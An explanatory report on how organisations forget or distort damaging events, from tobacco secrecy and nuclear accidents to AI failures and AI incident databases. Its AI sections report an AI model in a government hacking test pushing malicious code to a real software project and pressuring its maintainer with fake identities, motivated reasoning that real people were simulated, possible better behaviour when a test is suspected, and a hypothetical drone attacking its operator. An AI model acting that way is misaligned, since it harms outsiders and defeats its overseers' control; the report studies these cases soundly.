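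Historians on the smokers' side also came under pressure. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* reports that lawyers for two tobacco companies demanded the unfinished book manuscript of Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian due to testify for a smoker with cancer, and tried to have him barred from the case.

The secrecy broke down in the 1990s, when American states sued the industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. The owner of Liggett & Myers agreed to testify against the other companies, and former employees broke their confidentiality agreements. Lawyers for Minnesota alone gathered more than 33 million pages of documents. Under a $206 billion settlement signed in 1998, the companies had to open their archives to the public.

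Coraiola and Derry argue that the companies kept such damaging papers because they needed them to continue the deception. Lawyers had to know what the files contained to prepare a defence, and new managers had to learn what their predecessors had agreed to deny. Another, simpler reason may be that courts can punish a company for destroying evidence relevant to a lawsuit.

Coraiola and Derry suggest that forgetting work tends to be self-defeating because it depends on records that may one day become public. A single case can't establish this, especially one that researchers can study only because the records survived. If ten industries concealed a danger and nine of them destroyed all the evidence, historians would write about the tenth and might conclude that companies always keep the proof. The tobacco strategy also worked for about 45 years, long enough for most of the executives who began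 it to retire before it failed.

The tobacco companies were also unusually well placed to cooperate, because four of them had belonged to the same monopoly until the government broke it up in 1911. Coraiola and Derry expect such coordination to be weaker in industries with more companies and looser ties between them.

### The Kalamazoo River spill

In July 2010, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan. More than 800,000 gallons of heavy crude oil flowed into a creek and then the Kalamazoo River. Control-room staff misread the alarms and twice restarted the pumps. The leak lasted about 17 hours, until a worker from a local gas company reported the oil.

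Enbridge had little chance to hide what happened. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, could obtain the company's records and interview its staff. In 2012, it reported that Enbridge had known about defects in that section of pipe since 2005 and had not repaired them. Some of the evidence came from Enbridge's own inspection data, but the company no longer controlled the only copy of it after the agency published its findings.

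Even so, many Americans elsewhere have never heard of the spill. The huge BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico was still in the news at the time, which would explain much of this even if Enbridge had done nothing. The company did lobby politicians and run public relations campaigns, which critics see as forgetting work. It also offered to buy homes near the river. This compensated people who wanted to leave, but may also have scattered some of those most likely to keep the memory of the spill alive. It is unclear from the offer alone which effect the company intended.

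In Michigan, opponents of another Enbridge pipeline, which runs under the water where two of the Great Lakes meet, still regularly cite the spill as a reason to close that line. People seem to remember the spill best where it harmed them or where remembering it is still useful to them.

### State secrecy about two nuclear accidents

Governments, unlike companies, can classify a report or keep a whole town off the map. Two nuclear accidents within two weeks of each other in 1957 show how much the results of secrecy can differ.

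On 29 September, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant in the Ural Mountains in the Soviet Union. The plant was in a secret city, so people later named the accident after the nearby town of Kyshtym. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the next two years, but told the public nothing. A regional newspaper said the strange glow in the sky was the northern lights.

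Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, mentioned the disaster in a magazine article in 1976, assuming that Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story "rubbish". Medvedev then searched the research that Soviet censors had allowed to be published while suppressing news of the accident. He found studies of plants, fish and animals living in heavily contaminated places, though the papers did not explain how the contamination had got there. He used the species, the types of radioactive material and the dates to work out roughly where and when the accident had happened.

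The US Central Intelligence Agency also had reports of the accident, and released some in the late 1970s after a freedom of information request. Some critics suspect that it had withheld the reports to protect the American nuclear industry. This is possible, but intelligence agencies also keep such reports secret to protect informants. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident in 1989, 32 years after the explosion.

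The other accident was a fire in a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, on 10 October. It could not stay secret, because the authorities had to ban the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. An official inquiry led by the physicist William Penney reported within weeks. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, refused to publish the full report, partly because he feared it would harm Britain's chances of nuclear cooperation with the United States. The government instead published a summary that attributed the fire partly to the operators' errors of judgement.

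This manipulated the blame for the fire without concealing that it had happened. People remembered the fire but did not have the full account of weaknesses in the reactor's instruments and in how the authorities had organised the work. The government released the Windscale report in January 1988 under a rule that opened most official papers after 30 years, so anyone waiting for it knew when to expect it. The secret about Kyshtym lasted about as long, but people living near the Soviet plant had no such rule to rely on.

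### Forgetting that nobody planned

People also forget things that nobody wants to hide. At the British children's charity that Foroughi and Al-Amoudi studied, a courtyard bench with "BIGFOOT" carved into it commemorated a young man who had used the charity. He had died about seven years earlier, shielding his friends in a drive-by shooting. Staff used to gather on each anniversary. By 2012, the gatherings had stopped, and most employees who had joined since the charity's reorganisation couldn't explain the bench. Only nine of the 30 staff from before the reorganisation were left, and two of those had moved to other sites.

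Some of the stories that staff no longer told made the charity look good. One man had stepped between two young people with knives and talked them out of a fight. He mentioned it to the researcher only after repeated questions, though he had nothing to be ashamed of. The charity now worked mostly with younger children and had formal procedures for dangerous situations, so new staff had little use for the story.

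This is good evidence against assuming that organisations forget only when they have something to hide. But forgetting can still benefit people who did not plan it. As the old stories disappeared, long-serving staff lost their standing as heroes, and colleagues with professional qualifications gained authority. Someone who looked only at who benefited might wrongly suspect the new managers of suppressing the past.

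Organisations can also leave things out on purpose without hiding any harm. Michel Anteby and Virág Molnár studied Snecma, a French maker of aircraft engines that had relied on German engineers after the Second World War. According to Coraiola and Derry, the company played down the Germans' role to protect its identity as a French firm. Its motive was national pride rather than fear of a lawsuit, and many employees may have preferred the French version of its history.

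### Do people forget their own misconduct?

If people naturally forget their own wrongdoing, a company might forget its misconduct without anyone trying to suppress the memory. The psychologists Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino claimed in 2016 to have found this effect, which they called "unethical amnesia". In nine studies with about 2,100 participants, they reported that memories of unethical actions became less clear and vivid over time than other memories.

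The Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Unethical Actions Fade Faster* describes a study in which participants played a die-throwing game that allowed cheating. How well they remembered the game predicted whether they cheated. The researchers concluded that people forget their dishonesty because it is distressing, and that forgetting makes them more likely to be dishonest again. But the link could also arise because people who don't care much about cheating might cheat more often and pay less attention to the game. The State Appellate Defender Office describes another study that found similar results with imagined cheating.

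Other psychologists repeated the work on imagined actions and found no evidence of unethical amnesia. They also pointed out that earlier research would predict the opposite, because people tend to remember emotionally negative events well. A memory can feel vague and still be accurate, so a low vividness rating doesn't prove that someone has forgotten what they did.

The original data are also in doubt. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies it. Many Co-Authors, a project in which her collaborators record who collected the data for their joint studies, has an entry for the 2016 paper. Together with the failed replication, this is a good reason to give the finding almost no weight, although it does not prove that anything in the 2016 paper is false.

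The effect would make little difference even if it were real. The tobacco companies had indexed files, so they did not need anyone to feel vague about the past. At Guadalupe, the workers stayed silent about leaks they could see and smell.

### How to tell deliberate from passive forgetting

The pattern of missing records can be evidence of deliberate destruction, even if nobody can find an order to shred files. Suppose an archive has lost 40% of its harmless files but all ten of its embarrassing ones. If each embarrassing file had the same 40% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all ten would be about 1 in 10,000. With only three embarrassing files, it would be about 6%, which is weak evidence. These odds don't apply if the embarrassing files were all stored in the same basement, where a single flood could have destroyed them.

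The timing of record losses can also help distinguish deliberate destruction from neglect, since there is no reason for neglect to increase when a lawsuit begins. According to Coraiola and Derry, the tobacco industry moved from preserving its records to destroying them as it grew more worried about lawsuits.

Another check is to ask for the information, though this can take patience. At the charity, the researcher learned what the bench meant only after many conversations with staff. But when asked about the young man, one long-serving employee was surprised, then described the anniversary gatherings without further prompting. Unocal's managers, by contrast, told journalists that there was no spill. A refusal shows that the custodian knows the information exists, which rules out simple forgetting. It is not proof of bad intentions, because a company may be protecting customers' privacy or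 a genuine trade secret. The same difficulty arises when AI companies withhold data.

Both kinds can occur in the same case, as at Guadalupe, where managers lied to journalists while regulators got used to the smell. Punishing the managers would not have made the regulators more alert, and better-trained regulators would still have lacked access to the company's files.

Countering deliberate forgetting requires copies of records that the interested party can't alter, penalties for destroying evidence, and protection for employees who speak up. In four of the five cases of misconduct or secrecy above, the decisive evidence came from files that outsiders obtained through a search, a lawsuit, an official investigation or a disclosure rule. In the fifth, Kyshtym, a biologist reconstructed the accident from published research. The truth came out in all five cases, so they can't show how often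 such methods fail.

Passive forgetting is usually easier to prevent. The charity could have put a plaque on the bench and asked an older staff member to tell each new recruit the bench's story.

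## How particular AI failures have been remembered, distorted or lost

Most AI failures are recent enough that their witnesses are still alive, so few have been forgotten the way floods are. But people already retell some of them inaccurately, and in other cases the company that built the system held the best evidence and left out part of the story. The seven cases below illustrate how this happens. They are well known partly because of problems in the record or the retelling, so they can't show how common such problems are.

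### The neural network that learned the weather

Teachers of AI often tell a story about an army that trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly in tests but failed in use. In the story, the photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the pictures without them on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

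In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected many versions of the story of a neural network that was trained to recognize tanks but learned something else. Gwern found no original study, although several people had looked for one for more than five years. The versions differ on almost every detail. The network is supposed to separate tanks from empty forest, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cut-outs. Depending on the version, it instead learns to detect the weather, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Some people set the story in the early days of neural networks and others in the 1980s.

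The forum thread *machine learning and unintended consequences* turned up no printed version of the tank story earlier than one from 1992, which already calls it a legend. In *Detecting Tanks*, the blogger jefftk had thought that a widely used set of military images might be the source, but concluded that the 1992 article ruled this out. Later writers were less careful than the first, and Gwern quotes a 2003 computing textbook that presents the story as a real American military project.

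Gwern thinks the legend probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin speculated at a conference in the 1960s about whether an early network had really learned what its builders intended. The builders had put their data together in a way that avoided this problem, but the research then became secret and nobody followed it up.

A failed search can't prove that no such network ever existed, particularly if some of the research was secret. But one project could not have had all these different photographs and hidden clues, so most versions of the story must be wrong, even if one is based on a real project.

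The original source for a similar case still exists. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They wanted to see whether people would notice the flaw when shown an explanation of the classifier's decisions, and almost all did. Gwern found that by 2017 a writer was describing the classifier as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

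Many people tell the tank story as a parable, and they are right that networks learn the wrong clues. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported that networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and that in three of five comparisons they did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. There is little reason to use an invented example when real ones like this exist. Zech's study shows how large the problem was in a particular system, and other researchers can check it. Gwern also recommends using real cases.

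### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

An accurate account of Facebook's chatbots was public before the false one. In June 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about chatbots that bargained over how to divide books, hats and balls. The researchers trained them on 5,808 negotiations between people, then let them practise to get better deals. When two chatbots practised together and both kept learning, their messages drifted from ordinary English, because the score depended on the deal, not the grammar. The researchers therefore stopped one of the two from learning, so that the other always practised with a partner that wrote roughly as people do.

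The next month, a magazine printed an exchange in which two of the chatbots kept repeating the same few words. Within weeks, news outlets in many countries reported that Facebook had shut down its AI because it had invented its own language, and some said the company had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, replied that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI, since by that standard researchers shut down AI every time they stop a program.

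The false version is partly true. The chatbots did produce messages that people could not follow, and the researchers did put a stop to it. The false version mainly misstates their motive, since they wanted chatbots that people could talk to and had no reason to fear these. The headlines also drew attention away from an arguably more worrying finding, which was that some chatbots had learned to ask for an item worth nothing to them and later give it up as if it were a concession.

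Facebook released the paper, the code and the negotiations, so anyone can still check what happened. The paper that the stories were about already contained the correct explanation, so a better archive would not have prevented this distortion.

### The drone that killed its operator

Sometimes the first published account is wrong. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's written summary, he described a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could refuse it permission to fire. In this account, the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. After being trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

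The summary became world news about a week later. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The correction is probably true. Nobody has produced a record of a simulation, and Hamilton's second account agrees with the spokeswoman's. But an air force that wanted to hide an embarrassing test might issue the same denial, so outsiders depend largely on the word of the people involved.

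The difference between the two accounts matters, even though nobody died in either. If engineers had run the test, they could have reported how they awarded the points, how many times they ran it and how often the drone attacked its operator. In a thought experiment, the author decides what the drone does, so the experiment can show that a badly chosen goal might lead to a dangerous result, but not that any system has behaved that way.

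The society added Hamilton's correction to the page with the original summary, so readers who return to that page find both. Those who remember only a headline or read one of the many copies may never learn that Hamilton withdrew his story.

### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited number of users. Some soon posted conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In one, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and demanded an apology from a user who disagreed. The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a journalist at The New York Times. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife.

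People usually repeat only that the chatbot tried to break up a journalist's marriage. The newspaper published the full transcript, which gives more context. Roose talked to the chatbot for about two hours and invited it to describe its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. He acknowledged that he had pushed it in ways most users would not. This partly explains the strange answers, but he did not ask for a declaration of love, and he tried several times to change the subject.

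In November 2022, when Microsoft was testing the chatbot in India, a user had already complained on one of the company's public forums that it was rude and had said nobody would believe complaints about it. People elsewhere noticed the post only after the February launch. The post was public, but it could help later testers before the launch only if they knew to look for it.

Microsoft responded to the February conversations by limiting chats to five exchanges, because long ones seemed to confuse the system. It later changed the underlying model and renamed the product. Nobody outside the company can now put Roose's questions to the system he used, which is one reason to preserve old models. The public record consists of what users and journalists chose to save.

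These transcripts show that the behaviour was possible, but not how common it was. Suppose people had a million conversations with the chatbot. If 1 in 10,000 went badly and every affected user posted the result, there would be 100 alarming transcripts. There would also be 100 if 1 in 100 went badly and only 1 in 100 affected users posted the result. Microsoft could have used its logs to tell these cases apart. People can also fake screenshots, but Microsoft's decision to shorten the chats makes it hard to believe that the problem was invented.

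### Cruise's robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then started to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning, because the taxi had recorded it. A law firm Cruise later hired found that more than 100 employees knew before the company met officials that day. But Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. Its statements to the press said the taxi had braked hard and stressed that a human driver had caused the collision.

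California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident. The regulator said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video.

People often remember the Cruise case as a company hiding a video. According to the law firm that investigated, Cruise employees tried to play the full recording in several meetings, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody told the officials what they might have missed. The firm blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone about the video. Cruise paid for the investigation, which is a reason for caution. But the written reports matter more than the dispute about the video, because a bad connection can't explain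 why they left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

This is much better evidence of an effort to make people forget than a gap in the files would be. But the effort failed quickly. The federal regulator obtained the video within weeks, and the law firm's report and Cruise's admission are now public, so people remember the dragging better than any other part of the accident.

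### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Evidence took much longer to emerge after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The driver of a Tesla was using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

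Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the police and later the victims' lawyers asked for this data, Tesla said it did not have it. Years later, the lawyers' experts examined the car's computer with the help of a hacker and found traces of the upload. Tesla then found the file on its servers.

Tesla told the jury that it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. A large company can lose track of a file, and the mistake suited Tesla, but neither fact shows whether it hid the data. It would help to know whether Tesla failed to find data just as often when the data favoured it, but only Tesla has the records to check.

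In August 2025, the jury found that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers about the risks. It held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and the driver two-thirds, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that the driver alone was to blame. Retellings sometimes suggest that the jury punished Tesla for hiding evidence, but that was not its verdict. Whatever an appeal decides about who has to pay, the file was on Tesla's servers while the company was saying it did not have it.

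The victims' lawyers needed years, a court case and unusual technical skill to find this out. A family without these would probably have had to accept Tesla's first answer.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

Two organisations with different interests have investigated the most recent of the seven cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In July 2026, it was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network when some of them began to act against real people. In the worst instance, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

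The first public record is AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs a model acted against outsiders. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI and Anthropic both published longer analyses on 23 October. AISI released *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) with a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

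### Where the two investigations agree and differ

Anthropic and AISI agree on the basic facts. Anthropic counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, which brings AISI's total to ten runs. Both organisations say AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

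AISI and Anthropic describe one detail differently. In its August summary, AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic describes an outside developer who ran some of the model's code in a secure environment and warned the maintainers. The accounts are compatible, and AISI also mentions this developer later in its report.

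Anthropic and AISI each acknowledged problems on their own side, although Anthropic's first statement, in August, showed some sign of blaming AISI. That statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was about the need to discuss how to test AI agents safely. By October, Anthropic was calling its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI had already admitted in August that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had not watched the runs live, and in some of them the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. Anthropic concluded that the error in the instructions made it very difficult, and perhaps impossible, for the model to succeed within the rules.

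But the test's design can't be the whole explanation. AISI reports that the model sometimes broke the limits even when its instructions were correct. The other six models also had internet access and no safeguards, and only one of their 79 runs went wrong, compared with about one in five of Mythos 5's. The models may not have received the faulty instructions equally often, but the gap is large.

The organisations also ran different experiments, and their results seem to conflict at first. Anthropic replayed the incident many times without real internet access. In replays that started from an early point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. AISI restarted the model from the point where it was about to submit the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating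 that the maintainer was real and not part of the test. The model continued every time.

Timing may explain the difference. When Anthropic restarted the model in the middle of the attack or later, it stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the transcript was edited to show that the developers were real. Information about harm therefore seems to be much more effective before an attack than during one. But AISI edited a summary of the model's work, whereas Anthropic's early replays changed the reasoning itself, so timing may not be the only cause. An explicit order in the summary not to attack had a large effect even at the later stage. The model continued in only 3 of 25 replays, although with so few, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

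Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that Mythos 5 and other models gave about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the idea that the maintainer was part of a simulation. In 12% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June of that year. The researchers think that training which rewards finished tasks may have caused this, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to check. Anthropic suggests that an attack gathers a kind of "momentum", and both explanations could be true.

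Anthropic and AISI disagree most clearly about why newer models attacked far less in both sets of experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. AISI's caution is justified, because the figures would look the same if the newer models behaved well only when they suspected a test. The training explanation could still be right, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in it.

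### Who holds the evidence about Mythos 5

The full transcripts survive, including the model's written reasoning. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic may read them in full, and a larger group may read versions with sensitive details removed. AISI is also sharing them with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. The public has only extracts and the two organisations' conclusions. AISI and GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, removed what the model had left there. Some of it was malicious, so removing it was sensible, but outsiders can't compare the reports with the original traces.

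The complete transcript matters because the model's own summary was misleading. On long tasks, a model regularly summarizes its work so that it can continue without rereading everything. Mythos 5's summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet. An investigator with only the summary might have concluded that the maintainer was fictional. AISI replaced these words with neutral ones in its experiments, so its replays are not exact copies of the incident.

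Evidence can also survive without anyone knowing what it contains. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, that this search missed. Staff found it in August because they were collecting transcripts for METR, an outside body. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

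These incidents are easy to confuse with AISI's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in the company's three cases reached the internet through a configuration error, whereas AISI had given Mythos 5 access on purpose. Mythos 5 did not escape from a closed system in AISI's test, though a reader might assume it did.

### How the press retold the incident

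Journalists began to change the story within weeks. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, presents the two companies as equally involved, although OpenAI's model was responsible for two of the 19 actions. "Spree" also suggests many separate attacks, whereas AISI explained that most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The article itself is more careful and includes AISI's caveat that it had seen no clear sign of such behaviour outside tests.

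In October, Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) added in its headline that the model had continued its attack even when tests flagged the risk to real people. This happened in the replays, where there were no real people to harm, but a reader could easily think the headline describes the original attack. "Mercy" also implies that the model knew it was hurting someone and did not care, but AISI had said in August that it could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were real.

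Others made the incident sound less remarkable. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the result was "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing safeguards. He is right that both mattered, but a reader who knew only this would not learn that most of the models in the same test behaved acceptably.

These distortions are small compared with the tank story, and anyone can correct them by reading AISI's first report. But they show how soon a headline can depart from a detailed, freely available record.

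### Exaggeration and omission

| Case | What happened to the story | Main cause | Surviving evidence and who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank-spotting network | Probably invented, then retold as fact | Retelling without a source | No original study; printed versions from 1992 onwards |
| Facebook's chatbots | Distorted | Headlines that added a motive | Paper, code and data, all public |
| Air Force drone | Wrong in the first account, later corrected | A speaker's error and rapid copying | The Royal Aeronautical Society's summary with its correction |
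| Bing's chatbot | Kept by outsiders | Microsoft replaced the system | Transcripts held by users and The New York Times; any remaining logs held by Microsoft |
| Cruise's robotaxi | Partly withheld, then exposed | Reports that left out the dragging | Video held by the company and regulators; public report and admission |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Missing for years, then recovered | Disputed: concealment or a mistake | Crash data held by Tesla and the victims' lawyers; court records |
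| Mythos 5 | Documented from two sides | Both organisations chose to publish | Full transcripts held by AISI and Anthropic, and shared with METR |

An invented or inflated story damages a record just as an omission does. Leaving out the dragging made Cruise's taxi look safer than it was, and the drone story made it seem that a military AI had already attacked its operator in a test. Someone who believes both accounts is wrong about robotaxis and drones, and may worry about the wrong one.

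False stories are also hard to spot because they tend to illustrate their point so neatly. The tank story has a single hidden clue, and the drone finds a way round each new rule. The real cases include complicating details that a storyteller would be tempted to leave out, such as the user who was provoking Bing's chatbot and Mythos 5's faulty instructions.

People may also dismiss a real failure because an earlier story was exposed as an exaggeration. Someone who remembers that the drone story turned out to be a thought experiment could reasonably doubt a report that an AI model created fake identities to deceive a software developer, even though AISI has the transcript.

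## What AI incident databases record and miss

The best-known public database of AI failures, McGregor's AI Incident Database, began as a spreadsheet in late 2018. It contains reports and incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's statement. An incident is a short account of one event, which the editors write and link to the relevant reports. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). In mid-November, its home page showed an Incident 1828.

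### From a source to an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give them five tests. The source must describe a specific event and involve an identifiable AI system. The system must have helped to cause the harm, so editors ask whether the same thing would probably have happened without it. Someone or something must have been harmed or nearly harmed. At least one source must support the essential facts.

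On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus on trial in the Japanese city of Toyooka swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city published a notice suspending the service, and five days later the notice was in the database as the source for Incident 1825. The event passes the tests easily because it has a date, a place, an AI driver and a collision. But the city gave the cause as unknown, and it will stay missing from the entry unless somebody submits the results of the city's investigation.

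Before creating an incident record, editors check whether the database already has one for the same event. If it does, they attach the new report to it. A later lawsuit or recall also belongs with the original incident. For a new record, editors write a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and label the developer, the organisation using the system, the people harmed and the system itself.

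Software could help match reports to incidents. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, trained a small language model to rank existing incidents by how closely their text resembled a report. The right incident was in the top three for 98% of the test reports, compared with 58% for a standard keyword method. Editors have a harder job than this test, because every test report belonged to an incident already in the database and the model never had to recognise a new event. Editors also write the incident descriptions from the reports, so some descriptions may have drawn on reports used in the test.

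The rules deliberately exclude some failures. Editors normally reject mistakes that stay inside a test or a private draft, such as an invented legal citation that a lawyer removes before filing. They accept a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. They would accept a case in which a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not one in which the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

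This makes sense for a list of harms, but it excludes many cases that would show which safeguards work. It can also be hard to say what is outside the system, because Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include its human operators. A nurse who notices that hospital software has ranked an urgent patient as routine could count as someone outside the system or as part of its intended safeguard.

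### Four collections of incidents

Three other collections cover many of the same incidents. The largest is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. It uses Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies reports from the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC, an independent project that Charlie Pownall started in 2019, lists controversies as well as incidents.

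| Collection | Source | Who sorts the material | What it covers | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Documents that anyone can submit, mostly news | Human editors | Harm and near harm, with other risks listed separately | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit |
| OECD monitor | News articles from Event Registry | Mostly software | Incidents and hazards | OECD |
| MIT tracker | Reports in the AI Incident Database | Language models | The same incidents, with scores for type and severity of harm | MIT |
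| AIAAIC | Public reports, mostly news | People | Incidents and controversies | AIAAIC |

In early December 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The larger count doesn't mean the monitor misses fewer harms, because many of its entries are about harms that have not happened. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found that, in August 2024, a quarter of the monitor's entries were labelled as future threats. The OECD uses "incident" for an event that led to harm and "hazard" for one that plausibly could, so a near miss is a hazard there but an incident in the AI Incident Database.

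The collections also handle errors differently. In the AI Incident Database, editors can add later reports and rewrite a description if the essential facts change. If the evidence that AI was involved proves unsound, they can remove the incident. Removal keeps the list accurate, but someone who looks up the false story may find nothing. The Royal Aeronautical Society printed its correction to the drone story beside the original account, which seems better because it also tells readers that the story was wrong.

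Ledford found that the OECD monitor automatically took each entry's headline and summary from the article on the most visited news site, so an error in that article would go into the entry. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* directs people to the AI Incident Database to see source data or submit reports, so someone would have to correct a factual error in that database first.

The tracker's classifications can also be wrong. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study comparing eight language models with two expert reviewers. This is a sensible check, though experts disagree with one another about how to classify incidents.

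Agreement between these projects can be misleading because they share data. Our World in Data's chart *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* is based on the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, which takes the numbers from the AI Incident Database. A rise that appears in all three is therefore based on a single count.

### One scandal or thousands of incidents

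*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and identifies the ones that were hardest to record. Several of the researchers edit or run the database, so they know its problems well, but their review is an internal audit. They grouped the difficult cases by theme without counting them, so the paper can't show how common each problem is.

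One difficulty is dating incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials began using the faulty parts of the algorithm. It is just as hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care as a result. Atherton and McGregor's guide now makes dates more consistent, though no more certain, by giving editors an order of preference: the date of the event, then the date of the first known harm, and, only as a last resort, the publication date of an article.

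An incident count also depends heavily on what editors treat as one incident. The database records the Dutch scandal as a single incident, whereas counting each family separately would produce thousands. Neither choice is wrong, but a chart that gives the scandal the same weight as a bus hitting a wall is a poor measure of how much harm AI has done.

Some incidents have no identifiable victims. One concerns a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The recommendations may have harmed society without clearly harming any particular viewer. The editors include such cases, but Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

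Causes are often uncertain too, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. A legal duty to report would not fully solve this, since a company's logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Paeth and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty openly. One classification scheme in the database labels each technical cause as known or potential, and stores the relevant passage from the report with the annotator's reasoning so that later readers can check the judgement. But at the time of the audit, annotators had applied this scheme to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total.

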